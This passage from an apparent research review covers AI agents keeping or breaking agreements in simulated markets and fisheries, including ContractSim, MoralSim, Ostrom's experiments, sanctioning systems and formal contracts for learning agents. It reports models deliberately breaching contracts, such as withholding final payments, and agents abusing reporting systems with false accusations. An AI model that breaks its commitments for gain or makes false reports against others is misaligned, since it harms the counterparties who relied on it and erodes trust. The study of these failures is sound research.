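| Caterer | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 16% | 28% | $41 |
| Caterer | GPT-5.6 Sol | 29% | 50% | $55 |
| Caterer | Conditional complier | 3% | n/a | $49 |

As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol typically waited until the caterer had delivered everything and then withheld the final payment. This is the simplest form of the last-round problem, because the caterer had nothing left to withhold in return. Before its partner had committed a breach, the model complied on 83 per cent of its turns, which is consistent with making five payments out of six. Withholding the last payment earned it about $22 more per game than the conditional complier.

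Caterers are tempted to default at a different point, which depends on when they are paid. One of the 180 contracts calls for two of each dish in every delivery, for $180 in total, with payments of $62, $68, $12, $31, $1 and $6. By week 7 the customer has paid $173 and received three of its five deliveries. The ingredients for the other two cost about $48 at average prices, even if nothing goes missing on the way, and only $7 remains to be paid. A caterer with no stock left would therefore save about $41 by walking away. The customer would save only $6 by defaulting in the last week. (These are new calculations from the contract's terms.) Early payments help a caterer that starts with little cash, but also leave it little reason to finish. In one game that Sajja and colleagues reproduce, Claude Opus 5 delivered as promised until the remaining payments no longer covered its ingredients, then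 stopped, judging that forfeiting the payments was cheaper than cooking.

For the column on deliberate breaches, Claude Opus 5.5 read the agents' reasoning and classified each breach as deliberate underperformance, failed planning or a misreading of the contract. Averaged across the three models, 93.6 per cent of customer breaches and 55.6 per cent of caterer breaches were deliberate. These shares are provisional because Claude classified each breach only once and 63 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 162 customer breaches had no usable reasoning. Still, they contrast with the one-round games of Shi and colleagues, where most models' reasoning showed little sign that they had noticed breaking their word.

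A weakness of both experiments is that the agents did not make the promises themselves. The ContractSim agent reads in its prompt that it has negotiated the contract, but no negotiation took place.

Models were much more willing to cheat than to put up with being cheated. When their partner broke the contract first, they stopped complying in at least 89 per cent of games. Some took a while to react. Playing a caterer whose customer never paid, Claude Opus 5 spent almost $20 on average before giving up, while GPT-5.6 Sol spent nothing.

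### Whether the contracts were too hard to keep

Inability to keep a contract doesn't explain the customers' breaches. Customers only have to pay a stated sum on a stated date, and the classifier attributed none of their breaches to failed planning.

Sajja and colleagues tested whether caterers breach contracts because the contracts are too hard to fulfil. They compared contracts that the reference caterer could expect to fulfil 55 per cent of the time with progressively easier ones, up to 95 per cent. Breaches did not become rarer as the contracts got easier, as they would if difficulty were the cause. Adding clauses that forgive a shortfall did not make the models reliable either.

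The difficulty levels may have differed less in practice than they were designed to. All the main games used the same random seed, which seems to have been a lucky one, because the reference caterer failed in only 3 per cent of games even though the search had designed some contracts to defeat it nearly half the time. This low failure rate weakens the comparison between easy and hard contracts, but it also shows more directly that a program with no more information than a caterer has could keep almost all of them.

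Difficulty seems to explain much of what Gemini 3.6 Flash did as a caterer. The classifier classified about two-thirds of the model's breaches as planning failures, and the model earned less than the reference caterer. The other two models earned slightly more than the reference by breaking their contracts.

Changing only the story also changed how often agents cheated. Sajja and colleagues reran one high-uncertainty setting as a hotel buying cleaning services and as a start-up renting AI hosting, with the same rules and all sums of money scaled up. With both roles and all three partners pooled, Claude Opus 5's rate of unprovoked breach was 32 per cent in the original catering story, 44 per cent in cleaning and 57 per cent in hosting, although the hosting contracts were no harder to keep.

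### What an instruction can do

Breach rates fell sharply, to between 2.8 and 13.1 per cent, with either of two additions to the prompt. The first was an instruction to avoid breaking the contract unilaterally and to plan ahead so that the agent would not be forced to. The second was a statement that the game was repeated and that an agent that breached might lose future contracts with the same partner. The lowest rate matches the reference caterer's own failure rate, so a caterer could hardly do better. General advice to plan for several possible outcomes had no significant effect.

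The models earned less when they were honest. Customers' payoffs fell towards the conditional complier's, so most of their earlier advantage had come from cheating. The exception was Gemini 3.6 Flash, which stayed above that level by continuing to cheat. Caterers ended up well below the reference, probably because they were also less efficient. Even without the added instructions, once the scoring removed gains from weeks in which they broke the contract, they made only $40 to $45, compared with the reference caterer's $49.

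It's encouraging that one sentence can have such a large effect, but a company whose purchasing agent saves money by skipping final payments has little reason to tell it to stop. Sajja and colleagues expect that the people behind such agents may even encourage breach. The sentence about repeated dealings was also false, since no later contract depended on what the agent did. An agent that learned to check such claims might go back to its old behaviour.

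### Breaking a contract without orders to maximise

ContractSim's prompts told the agents to maximise their payoff, so they might have breached their contracts only because they were following instructions. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) gave its agents no explicit goal. It tested nine models from 2025 or earlier in MoralSim, an environment of repeated two-player games in which the more profitable choice is the less ethical one.

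In one scenario, two business partners have signed a contract to report their monthly earnings truthfully and pool them. Suppose they have 88 between them. If both are honest, each ends with 44. If one reports zero, it ends with 66 and its partner with 22. If both report zero, the total drops to 60 and each gets 30. A statement at the end of the month shows each partner what the other did, but no penalty follows.

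A second version lets each partner choose how much to report. The pool is then split in half and never grows, so an agent loses half a unit for every unit it reports, and the pair as a whole gains nothing. The only reasons to be honest are the contract and the hope that the partner will be honest too, whereas in a fishery an agent might also hold back to protect the stock.

No model consistently chose the ethical option. Across this scenario and two others, about users' privacy and a polluting product, models chose it between 7.9 per cent (Qwen3-235B) and 76.3 per cent (GPT-4o-mini) of the time. In the same games without a moral story, the rates were lower for every model, between 0 and 34 per cent. So models give up some payoff for ethical reasons, or at least because the prompt mentions them. Every model chose the ethical option less often when a bad month could bankrupt it.

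Most models did best in the contract scenario, which could be because the agents signed a contract or because they were partners. Backmann and colleagues point out that the agents in the other two scenarios are competitors. A scenario with partners who had signed nothing would help to separate the two explanations.

The scores also need careful interpretation because half of the partners in these games always cooperated and the other half never did. A conditional complier would stop cooperating with the second group after the first month and score just over 50 per cent overall. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 per cent, so it must have chosen the ethical option more than half the time even with partners who never cooperated. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 55.8 per cent and matched its partner's previous move more closely than any other model, which looks more like conditional compliance. That strategy is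 better by ContractSim's standards but scores lower on MoralSim.

### Whether breach is a mistake

Sajja and colleagues treat the models' breaches as a failure of rational commitment. The opposing argument is that the customer gains nothing by paying in week 11, since it already has all its food, will never deal with this caterer again and has been told to maximise its payoff. Sajja and colleagues accept that keeping a contract may not be in an agent's individual interest without repeated dealings, reputation or enforcement.

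Taken strictly, though, that reasoning proves too much. The backward induction that led to the lake being emptied in round 1 would also keep the customer and the caterer from ever trading, so neither would gain anything from the contract.

Sajja and colleagues answer with resolute choice, an idea from the philosopher Edward McClennen. A resolute agent compares complete plans before it starts, picks the best one and carries it out, even if abandoning it would later leave the agent better off. David Gauthier defended a similar view of cooperation. Suppose the caterer can tell what the customer plans to do before signing the contract, and signs only if the customer plans to comply. Both gain from the contract, so the customer does better by planning to comply than by planning to cheat and getting no deal. A resolute customer then sticks to that plan in week 11.

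Sajja and colleagues prove this under three conditions. Both sides must prefer a kept contract to no deal, the victim of a breach must end up worse off than with no deal, and the agents' plans must be visible in advance. They extend the result to conditional compliance, which protects a resolute agent from being cheated, provided that the threat to stop performing makes cheating unprofitable.

The proof's visibility requirement is demanding, though its defenders can point to an agent's past conduct or to the possibility that one AI agent could simulate another. But in the performance games the partner had already signed, so the model's plans could not affect whether it got a contract.

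The second condition causes more trouble because it allows the breach that GPT-5.6 Sol committed most often. Keeping a payment after the food has arrived moves money from one side to the other, so the $22 that the model gained per game cost the caterer about the same. An honest caterer made $49 on average, so it would still have had roughly $27 left. That is better than no deal, so it would have signed even if it had seen the breach coming. This is a rough calculation from averages, and individual contracts vary. Sajja and colleagues acknowledge that their argument does not always cover small, late breaches. A caterer that expected one might well insist on earlier payment, but their proof treats the terms of the contract as fixed.

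Repeated dealings make a stronger case for compliance. Let R be an agent's payoff when both sides keep the contract, T its payoff when it alone cheats and P its payoff when neither performs. If a breach ends all future cooperation, and the agent gives each new contract a weight of d relative to the one before, keeping the contract is best when

d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

If T is GPT-5.6 Sol's average as a customer, R is the conditional complier's average and P is the untouched $200, the threshold is 22/166, or about 0.13. For the lake it was 5/6. Even a small chance of further contracts would make the final payment worthwhile for a customer, so a model that pays when told about repeated dealings is responding sensibly to its incentives.

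Economists who study law offer a different defence, the theory of efficient breach, which says a party should break a contract when performing would cost it more than performance is worth to the other side. It can then compensate the other side in full and still save money. ContractSim's harsher settings can produce such cases. When tomatoes cost $3 and only three-quarters of an order arrives on average, each usable tomato costs $4. If the customer values an extra bowl of soup at $3, both sides could do better if the caterer skipped it and gave the customer, say, $3.50.

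The models' typical breaches don't fit this description. Withholding the last payment creates no saving, since the food has already been made and delivered. The caterer that walks away in week 7 of the contract described earlier saves about $48 in ingredients, but the customer loses dishes it values at $140. The victim gets no compensation in either case.

An efficient breach differs from an ordinary one because the injured party is compensated, so somebody has to set and collect the compensation. *Designing Electronic Markets for Defeasible-based Contractual Agents* (2013) describes an older market simulation in which trading agents can choose to breach, and the market itself calculates what is owed on an unfulfilled contract under whichever legal doctrine is in force. ContractSim's nearest equivalent is the deduction clause, which in effect lets the caterer skip some dishes for one week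 in return for an agreed deduction. The models added such clauses to their own contracts only when a prompt warned them that the other side might default.

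## Harvest limits policed by the agents themselves

Agents that agree on a harvest limit can enforce it themselves by fining one another, confiscating catches or reporting cheats. Researchers studied such self-policing in people long before they tried it with AI. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) compared groups that could only talk, groups that could only punish, and groups that could talk once and then punish. The title alludes to Thomas Hobbes's view that agreements are mere words unless backed by force.

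### Talk and fines among people

*Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1998) reports experiments in which each player divided a budget of tokens every round between a safe option, which paid five cents a token, and a shared resource, whose return per token fell as the group put more in. In theory, self-interested players should each put 8 tokens into the resource, more than is best for the group. Players had 10 tokens each in some groups and 25 in others. The larger budget left more room for overuse and made cheating more tempting. In a later series, also reported there, groups could write their own rules.

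| What the players could do | Tokens each | Share of the maximum yield | Agreements broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only invest | 10 | 37% | n/a |
| Only invest | 25 | −3% | n/a |
| Talk before every round | 10 | close to 100% | 5% |
| Talk before every round | 25 | 62% | 13% |
| Fine one another, without talking | 25 | 39%, before costs | n/a |
| Talk once, then fine one another | 25 | 85%, or 69% after costs | not given |
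| Write their own limit and fines | 25 | 93% | 4% |
| Could write their own rules but didn't agree on any | 25 | 56% | 42% |

(A negative yield means that the players would have earned slightly more by leaving the shared resource alone.)

The groups that talked met face to face and then made their choices anonymously. Afterwards they saw only the group's total. If it was too high, they scolded the unknown cheat with remarks like "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon", and the cheat usually went back to the agreed amount.

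In the groups with fines, everyone could see what each player had invested, and a player could pay a fee of 5 to 20 cents to fine another player 10 to 80 cents. Players often did this, although standard theory predicts that nobody will, because the punisher pays the whole fee while the entire group shares the benefit. They imposed more fines when the fee was low or the fine was large relative to the fee. Most fines fell on heavy users. A few seem to have been what Ostrom calls blind revenge, in which players who had been fined retaliated against light users they suspected of fining them. When there was no agreement to enforce, the fees and fines cost as much as the extra cooperation was worth.

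Fines helped more in groups that had talked first, but it is hard to say how much more, because the groups with and without fines talked different amounts. Groups that talked only once and had fines reached 69 per cent of the maximum after costs, compared with 62 per cent for groups that talked before every round and had no fines.

The 93 per cent for groups that wrote their own rules may also partly reflect which groups managed to agree on any. Ostrom's team brought back experienced players and let them decide whether to have fines at all. Four of the six groups agreed on a limit and a scale of fines, and two didn't. Groups that can agree on rules may be better at cooperating in the first place, so the gap between 93 and 56 per cent doesn't reliably measure what the rules achieved.

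### A cap chosen by vote

In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) built an AI fishery based on Ostrom's ideas. They tested it first with simple programs whose behaviour is set by a few numbers, and then with language models.

In the numerical version, ten agents share a lake that can hold 300 fish. Each agent chooses an effort between 0 and 1, and its catch is proportional to its effort and to the number of fish in the lake. The agent then eats a fixed amount and saves the rest, and it starves if its savings fall below zero.

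Each agent then picks one other agent at random and inspects it with some probability. If that agent caught more than the group's cap, the inspector punishes it with some further probability. The punished agent loses a fixed amount, and the punisher loses a separate amount.

After that, agents learn by imitation. Agent i meets a random agent k and copies its effort, its readiness to inspect and its preferred cap with probability

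1 / (1 + exp(−δ(P_k − P_i))),

where P is an agent's recent average payoff and δ sets how strongly payoffs matter. Two equally successful agents copy each other half the time, and the probability approaches 1 as agent k's lead grows.

Finally, every agent proposes a cap, and the median becomes the cap for the next round. Using the median makes it hard for one greedy agent to distort the result. If five agents propose 2, 4, 5, 6 and 50 fish, the cap is 5, and it would still be 5 if the last proposal were 7.

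This system catches few offenders. If every agent inspects half the time and punishes half of the breaches it finds, an over-fisher has about a 22 per cent chance of a penalty in any round, since each of the nine others picks it with probability 1/9. (This figure was calculated for this report from the rules.) The standard penalty is 10 fish, so the expected loss is about 2.2 fish, and an agent that over-fishes by more than that gains in the short run. A bigger group wouldn't improve the odds, because it has more inspectors but also more agents to inspect. Over-fishing can also spread by imitation, since an over-fisher that escapes looks successful and others copy it.

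Even so, punishment helped. When Gupta and colleagues switched it off after round 15, cooperation faded and the fish stock ran down faster. In separate tests with 100 runs per setting, stronger penalties generally lengthened survival when the fish bred at a moderate rate.

The agents' starting dispositions also affected the results. Altruistic agents began with low effort and low preferred caps, while selfish agents began with high levels of both. In a harsh lake, where the stock regrows slowly (a growth rate of 0.2), altruistic groups lasted longest. In a rich lake (a growth rate of 0.6), mixed groups did best, and altruists sometimes starved because they caught too little.

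Even altruists can choose a cap that is too high. By the paper's regrowth equation, the harsh lake can replace at most 15 fish a round, or 1.5 per agent, and the rich lake 45, or 4.5 per agent. The altruists' preferred caps started between 4 and 8 fish, so in the harsh lake every agent could have obeyed a typical altruistic cap and the group could still have caught all the fish. The altruists' low effort is a likelier reason for their survival than their caps.

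Policing may not explain it either. The text describes altruists as more willing to punish, but the parameter list gives them a 0 to 10 per cent chance of punishing a breach, against 40 to 50 per cent for selfish agents. If the list is right, the groups that lasted longest in the harsh lake punished least.

### Judging a breach in words

For the language-model agents, the same round consists of four short prompts. The first gives each agent its own strategy and the community's current policy, both in ordinary English, along with the effort and total payoff of other agents, and asks for an effort level. The second states the penalty for being punished and what the punisher will lose, and asks which agent, if any, to punish. The third asks the agent to revise its strategy and propose a policy for everyone, and the fourth asks it to vote on the proposals. All the agents then receive the winning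 policy word for word. Strategies are not copied automatically, so an agent imitates another only if it sees that the other is doing well and decides to follow.

In the numerical version, a catch of 5.1 breaches a cap of 5. The language-model version has no such test, and each agent decides for itself whether another has broken the policy. One policy that DeepSeek-R1 agents adopted by round 10 calls for everyone to reduce effort to 0.6 but allows flexibility for those who need more to keep their payoffs positive. If an agent close to starving fished at 0.8, one agent could reasonably excuse it and another could punish it.

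A rule in words can allow for hardship, which the fixed cap can't. But no agent can be sure what the others will punish, so the policy gives a weaker guarantee to an agent deciding whether to hold back.

The policies in the published examples limit effort, not catch, and this makes them more forgiving of a single breach. Under a fixed cap, like the earlier one of 10 fish, a single breach can end in collapse. Under an effort limit, catches shrink automatically as the stock does, and the lake can recover. The limit still has to be low enough. The harsh lake dies out in the long run if the group takes more than a sixth of the stock each round, while the rich lake can withstand up to three-eighths. (These thresholds are also new calculations from the regrowth equation.)

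### Which groups of language models survived

Gupta and colleagues tested seven models, all from 2025 or earlier, with ten runs in each condition. They gave every agent an altruistic starting strategy, such as preserving the lake for future generations, or a selfish one, such as catching as much as possible while fish are abundant. A run ended when the stock collapsed, when the first agent starved or after 50 rounds.

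| Models | Harsh lake | Rich lake |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Lasted longer from an altruistic start | Often reached round 50, especially from a selfish start |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o | Lasted longer from an altruistic start | About 30 rounds from any start |
| Smaller models | Collapsed early from any start | Often lasted longer from a selfish start, and altruistic groups sometimes starved |

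The clearest result is that DeepSeek-R1 outlasted every other model in the rich lake by more than chance would explain. The choice of model accounted for 28 per cent of the variation in survival there, and the starting disposition for only 2 per cent. It is less certain that the smaller models benefited from a selfish start, because the statistical analysis found no reliable evidence that the effect of starting disposition differed between models in the rich lake. In the harsh lake, the choice of model explained 6 per cent of the variation, and only one pair of models (GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B) differed reliably.

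The policies the groups adopted may explain why DeepSeek-R1 did well. In the published examples, both groups began by endorsing full effort. DeepSeek-R1's group had cut its limit to 0.6 by round 10, while GPT-4o's moved to 0.9, then 0.8, and reached 0.6 only around round 30. Gupta and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's results to a conservative or altruistic bias, but these examples fit a different explanation, that its agents cut back too slowly and then fished a depleted lake. With only one example for each model, either explanation could be right.

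Gupta and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see what had sustained the groups. With neither voting nor information about how others were doing, groups running on three of the models lasted 16.2 rounds on average. They lasted 17.6 rounds when agents could imitate each other but not vote, and 27.1 when they could vote but not imitate. With voting alone, groups with selfish starting strategies lasted 38.2 rounds. Without imitation, agents could not learn from the one that was overfishing most profitably. GPT-4o was an exception and lasted only 16.7 rounds with voting alone.

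A shared limit therefore seems to help even when the agents judge compliance loosely. It is unknown how much of the benefit comes from punishment, because Gupta and colleagues switched punishment off only for the numerical agents, and the language models could always punish one another.

### Returning the catch to the lake

An agreement is harder to keep when one member of the group has no interest in it. *Restitution Over Deterrence*, on the programme of the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, adds one greedy outsider to a fishery of cooperative language-model agents. The fish stock falls to zero within two or three rounds. Most of the models fail to prevent this through social pressure, although Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 partly restrain the outsider through conversation.

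The agents can punish a breach by majority vote, which immediately returns the sanctioned agent's catch to the lake. Voting improved results by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3 across four families of models, with eight runs using different random seeds. Unlike the earlier fishing agreements made in conversation, this one is partly binding, because an agent that loses the vote can't keep its fish, though the agents may decide not to punish a breach.

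In the paper's tests, ejecting the outsider and returning its catch after a delay both worked less well. An example with numbers that are not from the paper helps to explain why. Suppose the five-agent lake holds 100 fish, four agents take 10 each, and the fifth takes the other 60. Ejecting the fifth agent now achieves nothing, because no fish are left to breed. Returning its 60 fish immediately lets the stock grow back to 100. If they are returned a round later, they miss the breeding, so the lake holds only 60, and under GovSim's rules it would already have collapsed for good.

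Confiscation can also discourage cheating, because the offender loses its whole catch and not just the excess. If the chance of losing the vote is q, an agent that takes 20 fish instead of 10 expects to keep 20(1 − q), which is no better than 10 once q reaches one half. For an agent that takes 60, q has to reach five-sixths. Unlike social pressure, which works only on an agent that responds to it, confiscation lets the lake recover even if the outsider never learns, because the catch is returned.

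Ejection also gives self-interested voters a motive to convict an innocent agent. If four agents eject the fifth, each one's sustainable share rises from 10 fish to 12.5. They gain nothing by confiscating an honest catch of 10 from a full lake and returning it, because the stock would have refilled to its ceiling anyway. But once the stock has fallen below its sustainable level, returning anyone's fish helps all the others, so a majority again gains by convicting an innocent agent.

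### Reporting a rival

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, study such false accusations. One of their three simulated environments is a fishery in which 4 to 20 agents share a lake of 3,000 fish for 15 rounds. The agents can exchange public messages and see everyone's previous catch. They receive the rules in their prompts rather than negotiating them. These guidelines are adapted from a United Nations code of conduct for fisheries and require sustainable practices and honest reporting.

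Any agent can report another for breaking the guidelines. The sanction is removal, after which the agent earns nothing for the rest of the run. Half of the agents are well behaved. Ye and Steinhardt created the badly behaved half by fine-tuning some agents on harmful material unrelated to fishing, such as bad medical advice and insecure code, and prompting others to win at all costs. Some of those prompts also included a hint about abusing the reporting system or an explicit instruction to do so.

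They compared five ways of handling reports:

- Naive removes anyone who is reported.
- Checked sends each report to a small language model, which looks at the accused agent's recent actions and removes it only if it finds a clear violation.
- Backfire does the same, but removes the reporter if the checker rejects the report.
- RepVote gives each agent a reputation based on its past reports, so that reports from unreliable agents count for less.
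- EscRepVote lowers an agent's reputation further with each false report it makes.

Under RepVote, an agent with v confirmed reports and f rejected ones has a reputation of

(2 + v) / (3 + v + f).

Every agent starts with a reputation of 2/3. A report adds the reporter's reputation to the accused agent's suspicion score, and the checker investigates when that score reaches 2/3. One report from a new agent is therefore enough to trigger an investigation, while an agent with a lower reputation has to report repeatedly or have others report too. But an agent can protect its reputation by mixing true reports with false ones. After five of each, its reputation is still 7/13, or 0.54.

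EscRepVote replaces f with k(1 + 2 + ... + f), so the second false report counts twice as much as the first, and the third three times as much. With k = 3, the same agent's reputation would be 7/53, or 0.13. Agents are never removed for false reports, which protects honest agents that make an occasional mistake.

The table gives the fishery results. A score of 1 means a mechanism is no better at removing violators than choosing agents at random, and higher scores are better.

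| Mechanism | Fine-tuned bad agents | Told to win at all costs | Hinted at abusing reports | Told to abuse reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 3.14 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Checked | 3.76 | 1.24 | 1.15 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 4.23 | 1.62 | 2.00 | 2.45 |
| RepVote | 7.65 | 1.25 | 1.52 | 1.56 |
| EscRepVote | 4.47 | 1.91 | 1.77 | 2.23 |

In the fishery, even the naive mechanism worked fairly well against fine-tuned agents, because most of their reports were true. They filed many false reports in the other two environments, which simulate social media marketing and competing chatbots. Ye and Steinhardt attribute the difference to self-interest. A marketing agent gains from the removal of any competitor, honest or not, whereas a fishing agent has a particular reason to remove the agents that deplete its lake.

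That explanation is plausible but incomplete, since removing an honest fisher also leaves more for everyone else. Visibility may also matter, because everyone in the fishery can see the catches, and an excessive catch is probably easier to recognise than a misleading advertisement.

Agents told to win at all costs made so many false reports that, under the naive mechanism, most agents were gone within three rounds and the fishery collapsed. Checking the reports helped a little, and penalising false reporters helped more. Backfire did best when the prompts mentioned abuse, because it removed the agents that lied, but it also removes an honest agent that makes a mistake. EscRepVote was more consistent across all three environments, ranking first or second in 11 of 12 tests.

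These scores rely on another language model, GPT-5-mini, to identify which agents had broken the guidelines. Its results matched those of a more expensive checker for 81 to 89 per cent of agents. When it erred, it tended to miss violations, so some reports counted as false may have been true.

### Who pays for the policing

Policing a cap is itself a social dilemma. An agent that pays to punish an over-fisher bears the full cost, while everyone shares the healthier lake, so each agent would rather leave the punishing to others. Economists call this second-order free-riding. Imitation should worsen the problem in the fishery that Gupta and colleagues built, because agents that inspect less would save money and others would copy their apparent success. But the published parameters set the cost of punishing to zero, so the numerical tests show that punishment can preserve a lake when it is free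 and leave open whether agents would keep punishing if they had to pay for it.

The five-agent lake gives a rough idea of what an agent should be willing to pay to punish a breach. If the group holds the stock steady after a breach of 10 fish in round 1, each of the other agents ends up 22 fish short, as in the earlier table. A breach with five rounds left leaves each of them 10 short, and one in the last round leaves them no worse off. A self-interested agent might therefore pay a modest fee early on if it expected the fine to prevent another breach, though it would still rather one of the other three paid. It has no reason to pay for punishment in the last round.

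A fine doesn't put any fish back, so it helps the punisher only if the offender, or someone watching, behaves better afterwards. Returning the catch before the fish breed gives the other agents their 22 fish each even if nobody's behaviour changes. A self-interested agent therefore has a direct reason to vote for returning the catch in every round except the last, as long as it gives up little by voting.

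In Ye and Steinhardt's fishery, agents report for free and whoever runs the system pays for the checking. EscRepVote often saved money in the other environments, but in three of the four fishery tests it used more of the checker's time than Checked did, by up to 40 per cent. Free reporting also makes it easy to attack a rival with false accusations. A fee for each report would discourage these, but it would also discourage true reports, because an honest reporter would pay the whole fee for a benefit shared with every other agent on the lake.

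## Contracts with automatic payments between learning agents

An agreement is easier to police if software collects the fines, because no agent has to volunteer to punish a cheat. If the money goes to the other agents, the group loses nothing, whereas in Ostrom's experiments fees and fines used up part of the gains from cooperation. In *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) worked out how agents could agree on such payments among themselves.

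The agents are reinforcement learners, which learn to favour actions that have earned them more reward. Each learns only from its own reward, so a group of them can ruin a shared resource as thoroughly as the Q-learners did when they emptied the lake in one round.

Christoffersen and colleagues add a contracting stage before the game. One agent proposes a contract, which states who pays whom, how much, and after which actions. The others accept or refuse. If they all accept, the software makes the payments during the game by adding to some agents' rewards and subtracting from others'. If anyone refuses, all the agents play the original game. The others receive whatever one agent pays, so the payments don't change the total reward.

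An agent under the contract can still take any action, including overfishing, but it has to pay if it overfishes. The contract is binding only because the agent can't avoid this payment.

### A price on defection

In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Suppose each gets a reward of 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner gets 0. Each agent gets more by defecting whatever the other does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so two self-interested agents both defect and get 1 each.

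Now suppose they sign a contract under which an agent that defects pays t to the other. If the other agent cooperates, defecting earns 5 − t, which is less than the 3 from cooperating once t exceeds 2. If the other agent defects, cooperating earns t, while defecting still earns 1 because the two payments cancel, so cooperating is better once t exceeds 1. Any t above 2 therefore makes cooperating the better choice whatever the other agent does. The table shows the payoffs for t = 3, with the first agent's payoff first.

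| Actions | No contract | Contract with t = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| First cooperates, second defects | 0, 5 | 3, 2 |
| First defects, second cooperates | 5, 0 | 2, 3 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Each agent can expect a payoff of 3 with the contract and 1 without it, so both have reason to sign. Both then cooperate, because cheating a cooperative partner now leaves an agent 1 worse off than cooperating would, instead of 2 better off. As a result, nobody ever pays.

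The same device deals with the last-round problem in the fishery. Suppose a contract sets the limits of the group's best plan (10 fish each for 11 rounds, then an equal split of the last 100) and charges an agent slightly more than one fish, shared among the others, for every fish it takes above its limit. An extra fish is never worth more than one fish to the agent that catches it, so overfishing is a loss in every round. Emptying the lake in round 12 is part of the plan, but no agent gains by starting in round 11, and the backward induction never gets going. (This example is a new calculation.)

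### Why self-interested agents would sign the best contract

Christoffersen and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If agents can choose from a rich enough set of contracts and observe everything that happens, every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game with a contracting stage is socially optimal.

An outcome is socially optimal if it maximizes the sum of the agents' rewards. A set of strategies is an equilibrium if no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. The equilibrium is subgame-perfect if this also holds from every point the game could reach, including points that the strategies would never lead to. This condition rules out threats that an agent would have no reason to carry out. For example, an agent might threaten to refuse any contract that gives it less than half of the gains, but once it receives such an offer, refusing would leave it worse off.

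The theorem covers Markov games, in which each state depends only on the previous state and the agents' actions. The lake is one example, provided the state includes the round number as well as the stock.

To see why the theorem holds, let W be the largest total reward the group can achieve, and let Vᵢ be what agent i would get without a contract. A rich enough set of contracts includes one that specifies an optimal plan and charges any agent that departs from it more than the agent could gain by departing. The set also includes versions of this contract with added fixed payments, which agents make or receive regardless of what anyone does. The charges keep everyone to the plan, and the proposer can use the fixed payments to divide W because they don't affect anyone's choices.

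Each of the other agents accepts if the contract gives it more than Vᵢ. The proposer can therefore push every other agent down to Vᵢ, or a hair above, and keep

W − (the sum of the other agents' Vᵢ).

The proposer can't get more than this, because the others would refuse a contract that left them with less than Vᵢ, and the total can't exceed W. Suppose some equilibrium produced a total below W. The other agents would still get at least Vᵢ each, so the proposer would get less than this maximum. It could gain by offering the optimal contract with a little extra for the others. But no agent can gain by changing its strategy in an equilibrium, so every equilibrium must produce a total of W.

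(This sketch assumes that the agents answer one after another. If three or more agents all answered at once, two of them could both refuse a good contract, because neither could bring it into force by switching to acceptance alone.)

The agents may share the gains very unequally. In the prisoner's dilemma above, W is 6 and the responder gets 1 without a contract, so the proposer can keep 5 by combining the penalty of 3 with a fixed payment of 2 from the responder. The total is as large as possible, but the responder is no better off than if both had defected. A proposer also does better when its partners' alternatives are worse, so an agent that can choose its partners has a reason to look for ones in a weak position.

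### Hidden actions, small fines and rival proposers

The theorem requires the contract to charge the right agent. This is possible if everybody can see every action, but not if payments can depend only on the total catch.

Suppose one of the five agents takes 20 fish instead of 10 in the last round, and nobody can tell which one it was. Fining a random agent 50 fish was just enough to deter this breach when the fine disappeared, but a contract with automatic payments gives it to the other four. The offender then has a one-in-five chance of losing 50 fish and a four-in-five chance of receiving 12.5, which average out to zero. A larger fine doesn't help, because it raises the offender's expected loss and expected gain equally.

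No cleverer formula based on the total can fix this. Let g be what an agent gains by overfishing. To deter all n agents, the contract has to make each of them at least g worse off when the total is too high, which means taking at least ng from the group altogether. But the payments in a contract always add up to zero, so it can't take anything from the group as a whole. (Both arguments are new calculations, though the problem is a standard one in the economics of teams.)

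One solution is to bring in someone from outside the group. In *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a principal pays learning agents to do a task. The payments depend on outcomes the principal can observe, which may not show what an agent did. Because the money comes from outside, the agents' total pay can rise and fall with the result. But the principal may then pay for good luck and withhold payment after bad luck, and someone has to be willing to act as the principal.

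That paper also assumes limited liability, as is common in economics, so payments to an agent can never be negative. This rules out fines, so the principal has to reward good results instead. Simulated agents can run up unlimited losses, but a real one may run out of money, which is one argument for collecting a deposit before play.

The set of available contracts can also be too small. If the prisoner's dilemma contract can charge at most 0.5 for defecting, both agents still defect and get 2 between them. If it can charge up to 1.5, their best equilibrium is for one to cooperate and the other to defect and pay, which leaves them with 1.5 and 3.5, a total of 5. They are sure to reach the full 6 only when the charge can exceed 2. *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of the same work,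 shows more generally that richer sets of contracts lead to higher total reward, even when agents can't see everything. This guarantee is weaker than the first theorem's, since the higher total may still be well short of the best.

The proof also relies on a single proposer, which collects whatever the others don't need and so benefits from making the total as large as possible. Christoffersen and colleagues give a counterexample with two proposers. In a simpler one (not from the paper), two agents propose contracts at the same time, and a contract takes effect only if the proposals match. If each expects the other to propose nothing, neither can change the outcome by proposing something. Both then defect and get 1 each, although both would have signed the contract with t = 3.

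### Training agents to use contracts

The theorem describes what agents do at equilibrium, but learning agents have to find an equilibrium by trial and error. Christoffersen and colleagues tested whether they can do this in single-move games such as the prisoner's dilemma and in three longer simulations involving traffic, pollution and a common-pool resource.

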